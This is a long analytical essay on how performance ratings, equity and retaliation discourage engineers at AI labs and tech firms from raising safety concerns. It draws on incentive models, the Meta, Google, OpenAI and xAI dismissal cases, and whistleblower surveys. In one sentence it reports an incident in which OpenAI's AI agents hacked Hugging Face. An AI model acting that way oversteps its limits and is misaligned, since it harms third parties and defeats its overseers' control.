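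To find the best bonus, the company has to count the testing that it loses. Let *B*₁ be the value to the company of one more hour on features, *B*₂ the value of one more hour on testing, and *k* the hours of testing she gives up for each extra hour on features. In the version of the model where only features can earn a bonus, the best rate is

(*B*₁ − *kB*₂) ÷ (1 + *R*),

where *R* is larger if she dislikes risk more or if luck affects the measure more.

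If an hour on features is worth $300, an hour of testing is worth $400 and *k* is one half, the top line is 300 − 200 = $100, so a bonus for features is worth paying. If an hour of testing is instead worth $800, the top line is 300 − 400 = −$100, and any bonus for features makes the company worse off, even if the manager can measure features perfectly. Prendergast also concluded that a firm may do better without incentive pay, but his reason was that such pay can make reports dishonest. Here the engineer is honest, and the bonus only changes how she spends her time.

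Rakova and colleagues' interviewees similarly said that time pressure led people to goals they could measure easily. Trying to fix this by setting a target for the neglected task can recreate the problem. When one of Ali and colleagues' participants recommended tools for checking fairness, engineers asked him what score they needed, 80% or 85%. If he had given them a number, they would have had a reason to reach it and little reason to look for harms that the score missed.

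Holmström and Milgrom's model is about how people divide their effort, but objecting may take very little effort. An engineer who already knows that a product can delete customers' files can write to the head of the launch in ten minutes. The model therefore helps explain why nobody looked for a fault, but not why someone who found one would keep quiet. To explain her silence, we need to know what would happen to her if she objected.

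### A worked example of the cost

Nobody has measured how much money an engineer at an AI lab loses by raising a concern about a launch, so these figures are invented. Suppose a top rating adds $150,000 in equity, and an engineer has a 40% chance of getting one. She believes raising a concern would lower that chance to 25%. The expected cost to her is (0.40 − 0.25) × $150,000 = $22,500.

The company wants to offset this with a reward. If it rewards only the concerns that management upholds, and management upholds one in five, each reward has to be $22,500 ÷ 0.2 = $112,500. If it rewards every well-argued concern, whether or not management agrees, $22,500 is enough.

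The company pays an average of $22,500 per concern with either the smaller or the larger reward, but the two rewards give people reason to raise different concerns. The table shows an engineer's expected gain or loss after subtracting the $22,500.

| Chance that management upholds the concern | $112,500 if upheld | $22,500 if well argued |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +$33,750 | $0 |
| 20% | $0 | $0 |
| 5% | −$16,875 | $0 |

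A reward for upheld concerns encourages people to report what they can nearly prove. It doesn't make up for what they lose by reporting a 5% chance of something terrible, which a lab would presumably want to hear about before a launch. The reward also pays nothing four times out of five, so an engineer who dislikes risk would want more than $112,500.

The other reward also has a problem, because someone has to decide which objections are well argued. If the manager who wants to launch decides, the engineer may not trust him to be fair. If the judge is too generous, people with no chance of a top rating have nothing to lose and can collect $22,500 for each weak objection. The company would need neither reward if it could keep the engineer's chance of a top rating from falling when she objects.

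The $22,500 expected cost depends on what the engineer believes, so it deters her just as much even if objecting wouldn't lower her rating. It also leaves out the risk of dismissal. If she thinks objecting adds one percentage point to her chance of losing $1 million in unvested stock, the expected cost rises by another $10,000.

But people don't decide whether to object by money alone, and some will object despite what they could lose. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on hospital software, told his manager to write him up or fire him because he would not put patients at risk. Management reconsidered the update.

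### How far this applies to frontier labs

None of these studies compared the performance ratings of frontier lab engineers who objected to a launch with those of engineers who didn't. The interviews with ethics workers were mostly about fairness and similar harms at established technology firms, and many of Widder and colleagues' interviewees were contractors. Engineers at frontier labs can probably find another job more easily than most of the interviewees, but they may also have much more equity to lose.

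In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interviewee at a frontier company describes leaders who bring up their own worries and encourage staff to think about them, which may make it easier for staff to talk about danger. Those worries are about AI systems that speed up AI research, though, and discussing them in general doesn't delay anyone's product. Interviewees from frontier companies also described rapid development and massive commercial incentives.

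Equity could make the pressure from colleagues worse. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that employees may censor themselves, particularly if everyone is rewarded when the company releases a model or its market value rises. In Jae's account, a delay hurts the people waiting for a promotion, and if it also lowers the share price, it hurts every colleague who owns stock. This argument is based on incentives rather than measured effects.

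Anonymous reporting might help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Anthropic 90% for speak-up culture because its policy promises anonymous reporting of possible breaches and protection from retaliation. The score measures written commitments, not how staff behave. In the worked example, an engineer who reports anonymously avoids the $22,500 cost as long as nobody guesses who she is, but she also can't claim any credit at review.

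A more serious reason to doubt the comparison is that frontier labs have safety teams. They hire people to find dangerous behaviour in models and presumably rate them for finding it. For a tester on such a team, finding a serious fault is an achievement, so her case is very different from that of a volunteer in 2019. Holmström and Milgrom's model supports this arrangement. They showed that a company can do better by putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, because it can then pay strong bonuses in the first job without drawing effort away from the second.

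How well this protects even the testers depends on details the labs have not published. If a lab rates its testers on how many evaluations they finish before each launch, the safety team has the same measurement problem. The testers' ratings may still depend on feedback from product teams.

Engineers outside the safety team get less protection. They often learn of a fault first, because they wrote the code or switched off the filter, but their ratings still depend on shipping. Having a safety team can also make them less likely to speak up, because they assume someone else has checked. One engineer interviewed by Smith and colleagues said he trusted that coworkers had already approved a tool as responsible. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers at large technology firms, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Nearly everyone at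 a frontier lab must know that the safety team exists, which may make it even easier to assume that the team is handling the problem.

Such a team does give an engineer outside it someone to tell. A tester whose rating doesn't suffer when he objects can raise her concern for her, and she keeps her 40% chance of a top rating. But he may need her to explain the fault to the people running the launch. Even if he never names her, her team may work out who told him, especially if only four people knew that the filter was off. Her chance could then fall to 25%.

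## Meta and two dismissals for poor performance

Meta builds AI models, but two well-known disputes over its performance reviews concern its older social media and messaging products. In 2020 it dismissed a data scientist who had pursued fake political accounts outside her assigned work. In 2025 it dismissed a security manager who had warned for years that WhatsApp left its users' data exposed. Meta cited poor performance both times. Most of the details about how their managers came to see them as failing come from the employees themselves.

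### How Meta rates its staff

Meta's staff call their review system PSC, short for Performance Summary Cycle. Attaullah Baig, the security manager, describes much of it in the legal complaint that Frank on Fraud's *WhatsApp Security Chief Says Up To 500,000 Accounts Compromised Daily* reproduces. Meta rated people twice a year until 2022, when it moved to one annual rating with a lighter check-in halfway through. The steps follow the usual order, from self-reviews in January to final ratings in February. The annual ratings Baig mentions are, from lowest to highest, Meets Most Expectations, Consistently Meets, Exceeds, Greatly Exceeds and Redefines Expectations.

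The rating determines the size of an employee's bonus and regular stock grant. Managers can add a discretionary grant for "impact", even for someone with an average rating. They also choose whether the review includes a section on areas for improvement, so two people with the same rating can have very different reviews on file.

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would dismiss about 5% of its staff as its lowest performers, which increased the risk that a low rating would cost someone their job. That May, Business Insider reported that Meta had told managers of groups of 150 or more to put 15% to 20% of people in the lowest mid-year category, compared with a range of 12% to 15% a year earlier.

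In January 2026 Business Insider reported a larger change, a system called Checkpoint with two reviews a year and four ratings. Meta expected about 20% of staff to get the top rating, 70% the second and 10% one of the two lowest. A manager who is mildly annoyed with an engineer in the 70% group may find it harder to mark her down a little, because any lower rating puts her in the bottom 10%. Two reviews a year also leave less time for a warning to prove right before someone has to rate the person who gave it.

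### Sophie Zhang's assigned work

Sophie Zhang joined Facebook (Meta's name until 2021) in 2018. Her team fought fake engagement, meaning likes, comments and shares from accounts posing as ordinary users. She noticed that some politicians were using it too and began looking for such cases, partly in her spare time.

On her last day, in September 2020, she posted a long memo for her colleagues, which BuzzFeed News described in *"I Have Blood on My Hands"*. She wrote that Facebook took nine months to act against a network promoting Juan Orlando Hernández, then president of Honduras, and a year to start looking into one that harassed the opposition in Azerbaijan. By her account, managers told her to stop the political work and concentrate on her assigned job. She didn't think they meant harm. She blamed a shortage of staff and the company's habit of dealing first with whatever threatened its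 public image. She turned down about $64,000 in severance because accepting it would have barred her from disparaging Facebook.

Facebook disputed this account. Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told BuzzFeed News that specialised teams worked full time on political manipulation and had removed more than 100 networks, and that the company investigated the issues Zhang raised. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this area, argued publicly that she was describing fake likes, and that these were not among the most urgent threats. By Facebook's account, Zhang had neglected her own job to do other people's work.

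A manager can rate such work badly without disliking it. In an invented example, a team's goal is to remove as many fake likes as possible in 26 weeks. A week spent on commercial fakes removes 10 million, and a week spent on a politician's network removes 200,000. Someone who spends six weeks on commercial fakes and 20 on politicians removes 64 million, while a colleague who works only on commercial fakes removes 260 million. By the team's measure, she has done about a quarter as much as her colleague. Her manager can present both totals at the calibration meeting, and the group can compare them without having to consider how her 20 weeks on politicians affected voters in Honduras.

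Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts that most people on such a team would not pursue the politicians. Zhang did, and her case suggests that someone who does the unrewarded task can be dismissed for poor performance.

Still, a company can't let all its employees choose their own work, and neglecting assignments for months is a fair reason for a low rating. If Zhang's account is right, the more important decision came earlier, when managers who knew what she had found kept it out of her goals. We can't tell whether the subject of her work also counted against her without comparing her rating to that of a teammate who spent as long on an unassigned project that embarrassed nobody, and no such comparison is public.

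### Attaullah Baig's ratings

The same explanation doesn't apply to Baig, because security was his assigned job. He joined Meta in January 2021 and moved to WhatsApp a month later. He says he was its head of security, while Meta says his formal title was software engineering manager and that other security staff ranked above him. The events below are allegations from his complaint.

| Date | What happened |
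|---|---|
| August 2021 | First rating: Meets All Expectations |
| September 2021 | A security exercise shows that about 1,500 engineers could take user data unnoticed. Baig tells Suren Verma, a senior engineering manager |
| February 2022 | Rating: Exceeds Expectations. His managers discuss promoting him |
| September 8, 2022 | Baig sends a report on six security failings to Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, who had asked for it |
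| September 26–30, 2022 | Verma calls it "the worst doc I have seen in my life". Baig's direct manager criticises his performance for the first time and marks him "Needs Support" |
| November 14, 2022 | Verbal warning for unprofessional and disrespectful behaviour |
| February 24, 2023 | Rating: Consistently Meets Expectations. No promotion |
| August 7, 2023 | Mid-year rating: Significantly Above Expectation |
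| January 2, 2024 | Baig writes to Zuckerberg about security failings and retaliation |
| February 2024 | Rating: Consistently Meets Expectations. No promotion |
| August 8, 2024 | Mid-year rating from a new manager: Below Expectations |
| November 27, 2024 | Baig files a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets |
| January 17, 2025 | He files a retaliation complaint with the US labor department |
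| February 10, 2025 | Meta notifies him of his dismissal for poor performance |
| April 18, 2025 | Scheduled end of his employment |

Some accounts place the dismissal in February 2025 and others in April because Meta gave notice in February and scheduled his departure for April. CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation* gives April 11, the day he filed a second complaint with the labor department. It also dates the verbal warning to November 2024, which must be wrong if the complaint is right that he and Meta signed an agreement in May 2023 extending his deadline to take legal action over that warning.

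Baig received the first bad feedback three days after Verma read the report, from a manager who had praised his focus in June. The timing suggests a connection, but Baig had already been raising the problems with Verma for a year, and had received his best annual rating midway through it. In September 2022 he changed his approach and wrote a list of the problems for the head of WhatsApp. If his account is accurate, raising concerns did him no harm until he took them beyond managers who could ignore them.

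His managers said the reason was that he worked badly with others. The verbal warning cited dismissive and belittling behaviour towards other teams. A colleague had complained in October 2022 about conduct going back to July, before Baig wrote the report, and his manager cited that complaint when explaining the February 2023 rating. (CyberScoop writes that later ratings cited Baig's own cybersecurity complaints, but according to the court filing, the colleague's complaint lowered the rating.) Verma told him that without the collaboration problem he would probably have received Greatly Exceeds, two steps higher. Baig estimates that the difference cost him at least $1 million in bonus and stock, not counting the lost promotion.

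Both explanations could be true. A security manager has to tell other teams when their work is unsafe, and those teams then help judge how well he collaborates. In October 2022 Baig's manager told him to get positive feedback from two teams by the end of the year or his annual rating would suffer. The new manager who rated him Below Expectations in 2024 cited criticism from eight people who, Baig says, had been obstructing his work. His managers also reprimanded him for asking the payments team, "Do you understand the risks here?" That question is normal in a risk assessment, but it is easy to ask insultingly, and we can't tell his tone from a court filing.

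Baig's high mid-year rating in August 2023 fits his account less well. It came almost four months after his lawyers sent Meta a letter alleging retaliation, and he believes his manager was being careful because Meta was investigating. That is possible, but no rating could count against his account if he attributes low ones to retaliation and high ones to caution.

One could test this by looking at what happened to other WhatsApp managers at Baig's level whose colleagues complained about them just as often, but who had not reported security failings to Cathcart. Meta presumably has those records. Baig's legal complaint includes only partial evidence, such as a director's remark that the 2025 layoffs would take two to four people from a typical organisation of about 150. Being one of those few was unusual, but Baig already had a low mid-year rating, and the dispute is about why he had it.

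Baig also used the reviews to report problems. In January 2024, WhatsApp's head of engineering, Nitin Gupta, asked him for feedback on his manager. In his answer, Baig warned that Meta had made a "false commitment" to Ireland's privacy regulator, because tens of thousands of employees could still open tables of WhatsApp data. He says Gupta stopped messaging him privately after that. In his self-review the following January, he described breaches of a federal privacy order and the retaliation he believed he had suffered. Through the reviews, his warnings reached senior people in writing, but his managers had already heard most of them. A month after the self-review, Meta told him he was losing his job.

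### "This company runs on PSC"

Part of the complaint concerns colleagues who, as far as it shows, had raised no objections. In October 2023, Baig writes, his team and two others agreed to build a login check and a tool for recovering hijacked accounts. Months later the other teams had done nothing. When Baig raised this with one of their managers in June 2024, the manager allegedly said that his engineers had to do busywork to get good ratings and that "This company runs on PSC." The other team's manager had allegedly asked in March what his team would do if the security team fixed the problem.

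Baig's team eventually built the recovery tool itself and released it to 5% of users in December 2024. About 25,000 people a day used it to get their accounts back. From this, Baig estimates that attackers were hijacking 500,000 accounts a day across WhatsApp, assuming the 5% were typical users. Three days after the release, his manager ordered the tool withdrawn.

Baig also alleges that another team manipulated its own figures for harm to users at the beginning and end of each review cycle. He says nobody independently audited the figures. Manipulating them could make a team's work look more effective than it was. Suppose attackers hijack 100,000 accounts a day all year. If a team reports 120,000 in January and 80,000 in December, it appears to have cut the problem by a third, and everyone on the team can claim that as an achievement in their self-review.

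These descriptions of private conversations come from one man, who has an interest in winning his lawsuit. If they are accurate, Meta's reviews weakened WhatsApp's security whether or not anyone retaliated against him. In his telling, the two managers knew about the hijacked accounts but were rewarded more for other work, so they had a reason to neglect the problem even without fearing punishment for speaking up.

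### Meta's response and the court case

Meta denies retaliating. Carl Woog, a WhatsApp vice president, told CyberScoop that the suit followed "a familiar playbook" in which someone loses a job over poor performance and then makes distorted claims in public. In the complaint, Baig says that Woog called his 2022 report a "foundational doc" in a meeting and later gave him very negative feedback for his annual review.

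The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates such complaints for the labor department, sided with Meta. In a letter of February 13, 2025, it found that Baig's reports probably did not qualify for legal protection. It also saw no likely connection between the reports and his treatment, largely because Meta had repeatedly raised concerns about his performance or behaviour in the meantime. Baig says that those expressions of concern were the retaliation, which weakens OSHA's second argument.

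A Meta spokesperson said the investigation had cleared the company over the firing. But the February letter came three days after Meta gave him notice, and it concerned a complaint he had made before the notice. In a second letter, on April 14, OSHA notified him that it had rejected his complaint. He had filed his complaint about the dismissal three days earlier, so if this letter covered the firing at all, OSHA had hardly any time to investigate it. According to his court filing, he still had no final decision in September.

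Baig sued in federal court on September 8, 2025, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report certain kinds of fraud or breaches of securities rules. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit on March 23, 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), she found that he had not sufficiently alleged that he reported violations of SEC rules on cybersecurity disclosures, and had not pleaded the elements of securities or wire fraud. His reports also did not concern internal accounting controls, as Kim explains in *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now* (2026).

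The ruling therefore did not decide whether Meta lowered Baig's ratings because of his warnings. Under this law, an engineer whose manager admitted in an email to marking her down for a privacy warning could still lose if the warning was not about something the law covers.

Beeler dismissed the suit without prejudice, so Baig could refile. By late October 2026 he was on the fourth version of his complaint, and Meta had asked the court to dismiss it permanently, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. Meta argues that he is repeating theories the court has already rejected, and that he has not shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about the reports he says the law protects.

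Baig's SEC complaint cannot explain his Below Expectations rating, which came more than three months earlier, but it could help explain his dismissal. Baig says he told Zuckerberg about the complaint on December 4, 2024, 68 days before Meta gave him notice. He would still have to show a link between what Zuckerberg knew and the managers who judged his performance. An employee who hides a report from her manager to protect her rating could face the same difficulty if the rating falls anyway.

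## Evidence from inside Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic

Baig's ratings are public because he put them in a court filing. Nothing similar is available for the best-known dismissals at Google, OpenAI and xAI. Google and OpenAI gave reasons other than poor performance, and xAI's reason is not public. OpenAI also pressured departing staff through their stock. These disputes are evidence of how AI companies treat people who object, but very little of that evidence concerns performance reviews.

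### Timnit Gebru at Google

Gebru co-led a Google team that studied AI ethics. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system that later powered ChatGPT. Her manager approved it, but executives then blocked its publication, according to *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies.

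Gebru and Google disagree about whether she resigned or was fired. Google said that the paper fell short of its standards, that she had set conditions for staying, and that it was accepting her resignation. Gebru says she had not resigned. Google ended her employment immediately, citing an email she had sent to colleagues that it considered inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

That last reason could have come from a performance review, but no rating is known to have played a part. Her manager supported her on the paper, but the people who stopped it ranked above him. A high rating from a sympathetic manager gives little protection against executives who disagree with both of them.

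AIWI links the case to an open letter with 7,000 signatures, a congressional inquiry and the creation of Google's responsible AI unit. The dispute may therefore have changed Google more than the paper would have, although Gebru no longer worked there.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and later dismissals at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner worked on an OpenAI safety team until the company fired him in 2024. The Information reported at the time that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises Aschenbrenner's own account, which he gave later in a podcast interview.

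He says he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models. He showed it to a few colleagues and leaders, who mostly called it helpful. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. Leadership was very unhappy about this, and human resources gave him an official warning.

Several months later, OpenAI objected to a document on safety and security that Aschenbrenner had shared with outside researchers. He says the part OpenAI considered sensitive was a line about planning for AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, by 2027 or 2028, and that OpenAI had already published a similar timeline. He also says the company told him that it fired him, rather than giving him a warning, because of the earlier memo.

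OpenAI did not respond to Transformer, but a spokeswoman later denied that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had led to his departure. Comparing his case with those of colleagues who shared similar documents but did not write to the board would help test the two accounts. Aschenbrenner says such sharing was normal, so there should have been many such colleagues, and if OpenAI gave them at most a warning, his account becomes more likely. Izmailov's case may support OpenAI's account, because OpenAI dismissed him too and he is not publicly known to have written a similar memo, but what he allegedly leaked is not publicly known either.

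Aschenbrenner mentions no performance rating. The closest thing in his account is the official warning, which, like a bad rating, could count against him months later. But it was a disciplinary measure, so it isn't evidence of how OpenAI's managers rate people who object. Aschenbrenner and Baig both say their managers tolerated their warnings until they took them to someone higher up.

OpenAI has since dismissed at least four more people in safety-related disputes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her case is the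 clearest example of safety dissent among all these dismissals, because she opposed a particular launch. The timing is suspicious, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether the accusation against her is true.

The other three were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whose dismissal OpenAI announced on October 1, 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

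*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three writers who side with the researchers, gives more detail. Korbak had been a contact for outside evaluators investigating an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

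The three researchers say they do not believe they went beyond "the mandates of our jobs". Whether they did depends partly on what their jobs were. If Korbak's written goals included helping the evaluators, that would support his position, although the goals might not specify which documents he could share. OpenAI has not published the goals or the evidence for its accusation.

A company that accuses an employee of misconduct does not need a low rating to dismiss her. A performance improvement plan would take weeks or months, and she might meet its targets. The absence of ratings from the OpenAI cases is therefore unsurprising, and good ratings probably would not have saved anyone's job.

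### Devin Kim at xAI

Kim, an engineer, was one of xAI's early hires in 2024, and the company promoted him to an important leadership position within months. It dismissed him in September 2025. He sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court on June 9, 2026, alleging retaliation and wrongful discharge, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

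The lawsuit says Kim repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety, particularly in its chatbot Grok, and that this virtually guaranteed it would break the law. He warned of harms ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's directions and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. Ba allegedly fired him abruptly, just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders, which Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) also mentions.

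If this is accurate, Kim was defending what the head of the company wanted against a supervisor who didn't want it. Burris would call that supportive voice. Supervisors usually give better ratings to employees who use it, but Kim was arguing with his own supervisor.

Kim's early promotion is only slight evidence against the view that he was simply bad at his job. It came about a year before the dismissal, and people who do well as engineers sometimes do badly as managers. His ratings, if xAI gave him any, are not public. The planned presentation is better evidence, though it would help to know whether Ba had decided on the dismissal before he learned of the presentation. xAI laid off hundreds of data annotation staff at short notice that month, so an abrupt dismissal there was not unusual in itself.

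xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to questions about the lawsuit, and no later answer from them or ruling by the court has come to light. For now the public has only Kim's side. He has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, meaning stock they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. According to AIWI, that was 85% of his family's net worth.

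After press coverage, OpenAI backed down. A post on the web forum LessWrong, which AIWI cites, estimated that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees and counted only five who had publicly confirmed their release.

These agreements had nothing to do with ratings and applied only when someone left, so they are not evidence of how OpenAI treated employees who objected. But they did make that treatment harder to discover. An engineer who resigned because she got a worse rating after objecting would have had to give up her stock to say so publicly.

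In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that the signers wanted AI companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed, and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and safety leaders.

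About half of the signers stayed anonymous, including everyone still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only named signer still working for either company. The current OpenAI employees evidently thought it was too risky to ask openly for protection from retaliation without already having it. That is good evidence of a chilling effect, at least among the people who cared enough to sign. They might have feared for their jobs, their stock, their ratings, or all three.

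### What insiders say anonymously

An employee at a frontier company told AIWI that someone who used the official reporting channels would probably face "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Such consequences could include a slightly lower rating, a dull new assignment or a manager who stops asking for the person's opinion. Another insider did not know the company's whistleblowing procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. These accounts come from only two people, and AIWI's work probably attracts insiders who are already worried. But if the first employee is right, news reports will miss most of what happens, because they rarely cover something as small as a slightly lower rating.

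AIWI is also surveying employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The questions cover what concerns people have, what stops them from raising concerns, which channels they could use and how their company evaluates what they report. The core part takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. AIWI plans a report but has not yet published results or a sample size.

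When the results appear, they will probably describe fear better than punishment, because the announced topics don't include performance ratings before and after someone raised a concern. As in the interview studies, people choose whether to take part. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it will not compare companies. It plans to filter out impostors by asking questions only insiders could answer and checking for inconsistent responses. It can't ask for proof of employment without losing the anonymity that makes people willing to answer.

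Another recent survey does have results, but they are hard to interpret. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by the firm Movchan Agency, which found that 82% of "AI workers" had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing equity. "AI workers" can include many people who have never worked at a frontier lab. The question also covered concerns about a system's accuracy or capability, so someone who let a colleague exaggerate in a sales demonstration would count towards the 82%.

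Some insiders take their concerns to journalists instead. AIWI collected 16 anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026, six of them about OpenAI and five about xAI. In one, insiders reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released. Testers with less time will find fewer faults to report, even if they feel comfortable reporting them.

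Anonymity may not last, either. According to the same collection, OpenAI's security team built a special version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails and Slack messages. The team used it to compare news stories with internal documents and identify who could have seen the leaked information.

### Dissent in the open

Some staff have recently objected in public and kept their jobs. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several colleagues who still worked there then endorsed his concerns. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition called "pacing the frontier". This is a large change from 2024, when OpenAI staff would sign a letter only anonymously.

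Curi attributes researchers' influence to their scarcity. The best are so hard to replace that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Their perks include favourable vesting schedules, which let them keep more of their stock if they leave. Researchers and employees say they helped push OpenAI towards supporting regulation. OpenAI's president also dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticised, though executives also faced political pressure from outside the company.

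This protection is probably very uneven. A company will put up with a lot from someone it can't replace, but an engineer with an average rating and unvested stock has less leverage. Even well-known researchers can misjudge how much they have. Curi's article appeared the day after OpenAI announced the three dismissals.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Employees are arguing about whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some of them think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

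This is good evidence that people at both companies voice some safety dissent, since internal debate requires people to speak up. It is weaker evidence that they can do so safely. Mills's sources spoke to a reporter anonymously. Some said they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives were out of touch with the risks. We don't know how many of them had raised these concerns with a manager.

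OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work. Employees' objections may have contributed to these decisions, but executives have their own reasons for caution after a year of security incidents.

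The risk of dissent also depends on whom an employee is disagreeing with. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written about pacing AI development, so an employee there who says that progress is too fast is largely agreeing with him. In Prendergast's model, a yes man at such a company would say the same thing. Objecting to next month's launch is riskier, because a particular manager wants that launch and may have promised a date.

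In an article about the Anthropic resignation, Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher named Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, reviews have not filled the senior ranks with people who never worry, as they might if objecting reliably kept people from being promoted. But employees can worry without delaying a launch, and a senior researcher may not rate anyone. The ratings of the colleagues who endorsed Coxon's criticism would be a better test. Anthropic reviews its staff twice a year, so it will soon have rated all those who stay, and it could compare their ratings with those of similar colleagues who said nothing.

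### What public cases leave out

A concern usually becomes public because something went wrong. If a tester reports a fault, her manager delays the launch and she gets a good rating, no journalist hears about it and nobody sues. The same is true if she notices the fault and never mentions it. We therefore can't work out from public cases how often objecting leads to punishment, even if every account is accurate.

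The invented figures below show how large the error can be. Staff at each of two labs raise 1,000 concerns in a year. At Lab A, people who suffer retaliation often go public. At Lab B, retaliation is ten times as common, but most people have signed exit agreements or are afraid to talk.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Concerns followed by retaliation | 30 | 300 |
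| Retaliation cases that become public | 15 | 3 |
| Other concerns that become public | 10 | 2 |
| Share of public cases with retaliation | 60% | 60% |

A researcher who studied only the public cases would find the same rate at both labs. If she counted cases instead, Lab A would look five times worse, even though objecting is much safer there.

This makes company records hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, grades AI companies and keeps notes on their reporting cultures. Its notes from late 2025 list these cases.

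| Company | Publicly known cases |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | None since summer 2025 |
| OpenAI | None since summer 2025, after earlier resignations and disputes over exit agreements |
| Google | A former Cloud director alleges that his supervisor blacklisted him for reporting misconduct, including drunkenness at work |
| Meta | A dispute with a former policy director over a non-disparagement agreement |
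| xAI | A leak about a project that asked more than 200 employees to film their faces to train Grok |
| Alibaba Cloud | The 2021 dismissal of an employee who had accused her manager of sexual assault |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | None, and no leaks |

DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, have the cleanest records on the list. They may treat dissenters well, or their employees may have nobody they can safely tell. Several of the other entries concern serious misconduct or privacy rather than AI safety. A clean record can also end quickly, as OpenAI's did when it dismissed the safety executive only weeks later.

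The best systematic attempt to learn from public cases is *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), which drew its cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Seventeen of the 30 whistleblowers (57%) suffered retaliation, and the facts were unclear for three more, so the share could be as high as 67%.

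Beri and Baker explain that their sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, and that it favours famous cases. Someone whose company fixed the problem quietly, or whose report nobody acted on, would not be on either list. The 60% figure is therefore not a sound estimate of an AI lab engineer's chance of retaliation.

The way researchers collect cases affects other results too. Only four of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, while 16 of the 22 cases in AIWI's collection are anonymous. The lists that Beri and Baker used consist mostly of people who became famous under their own names, though AI employees may also be more frightened than whistleblowers used to be.

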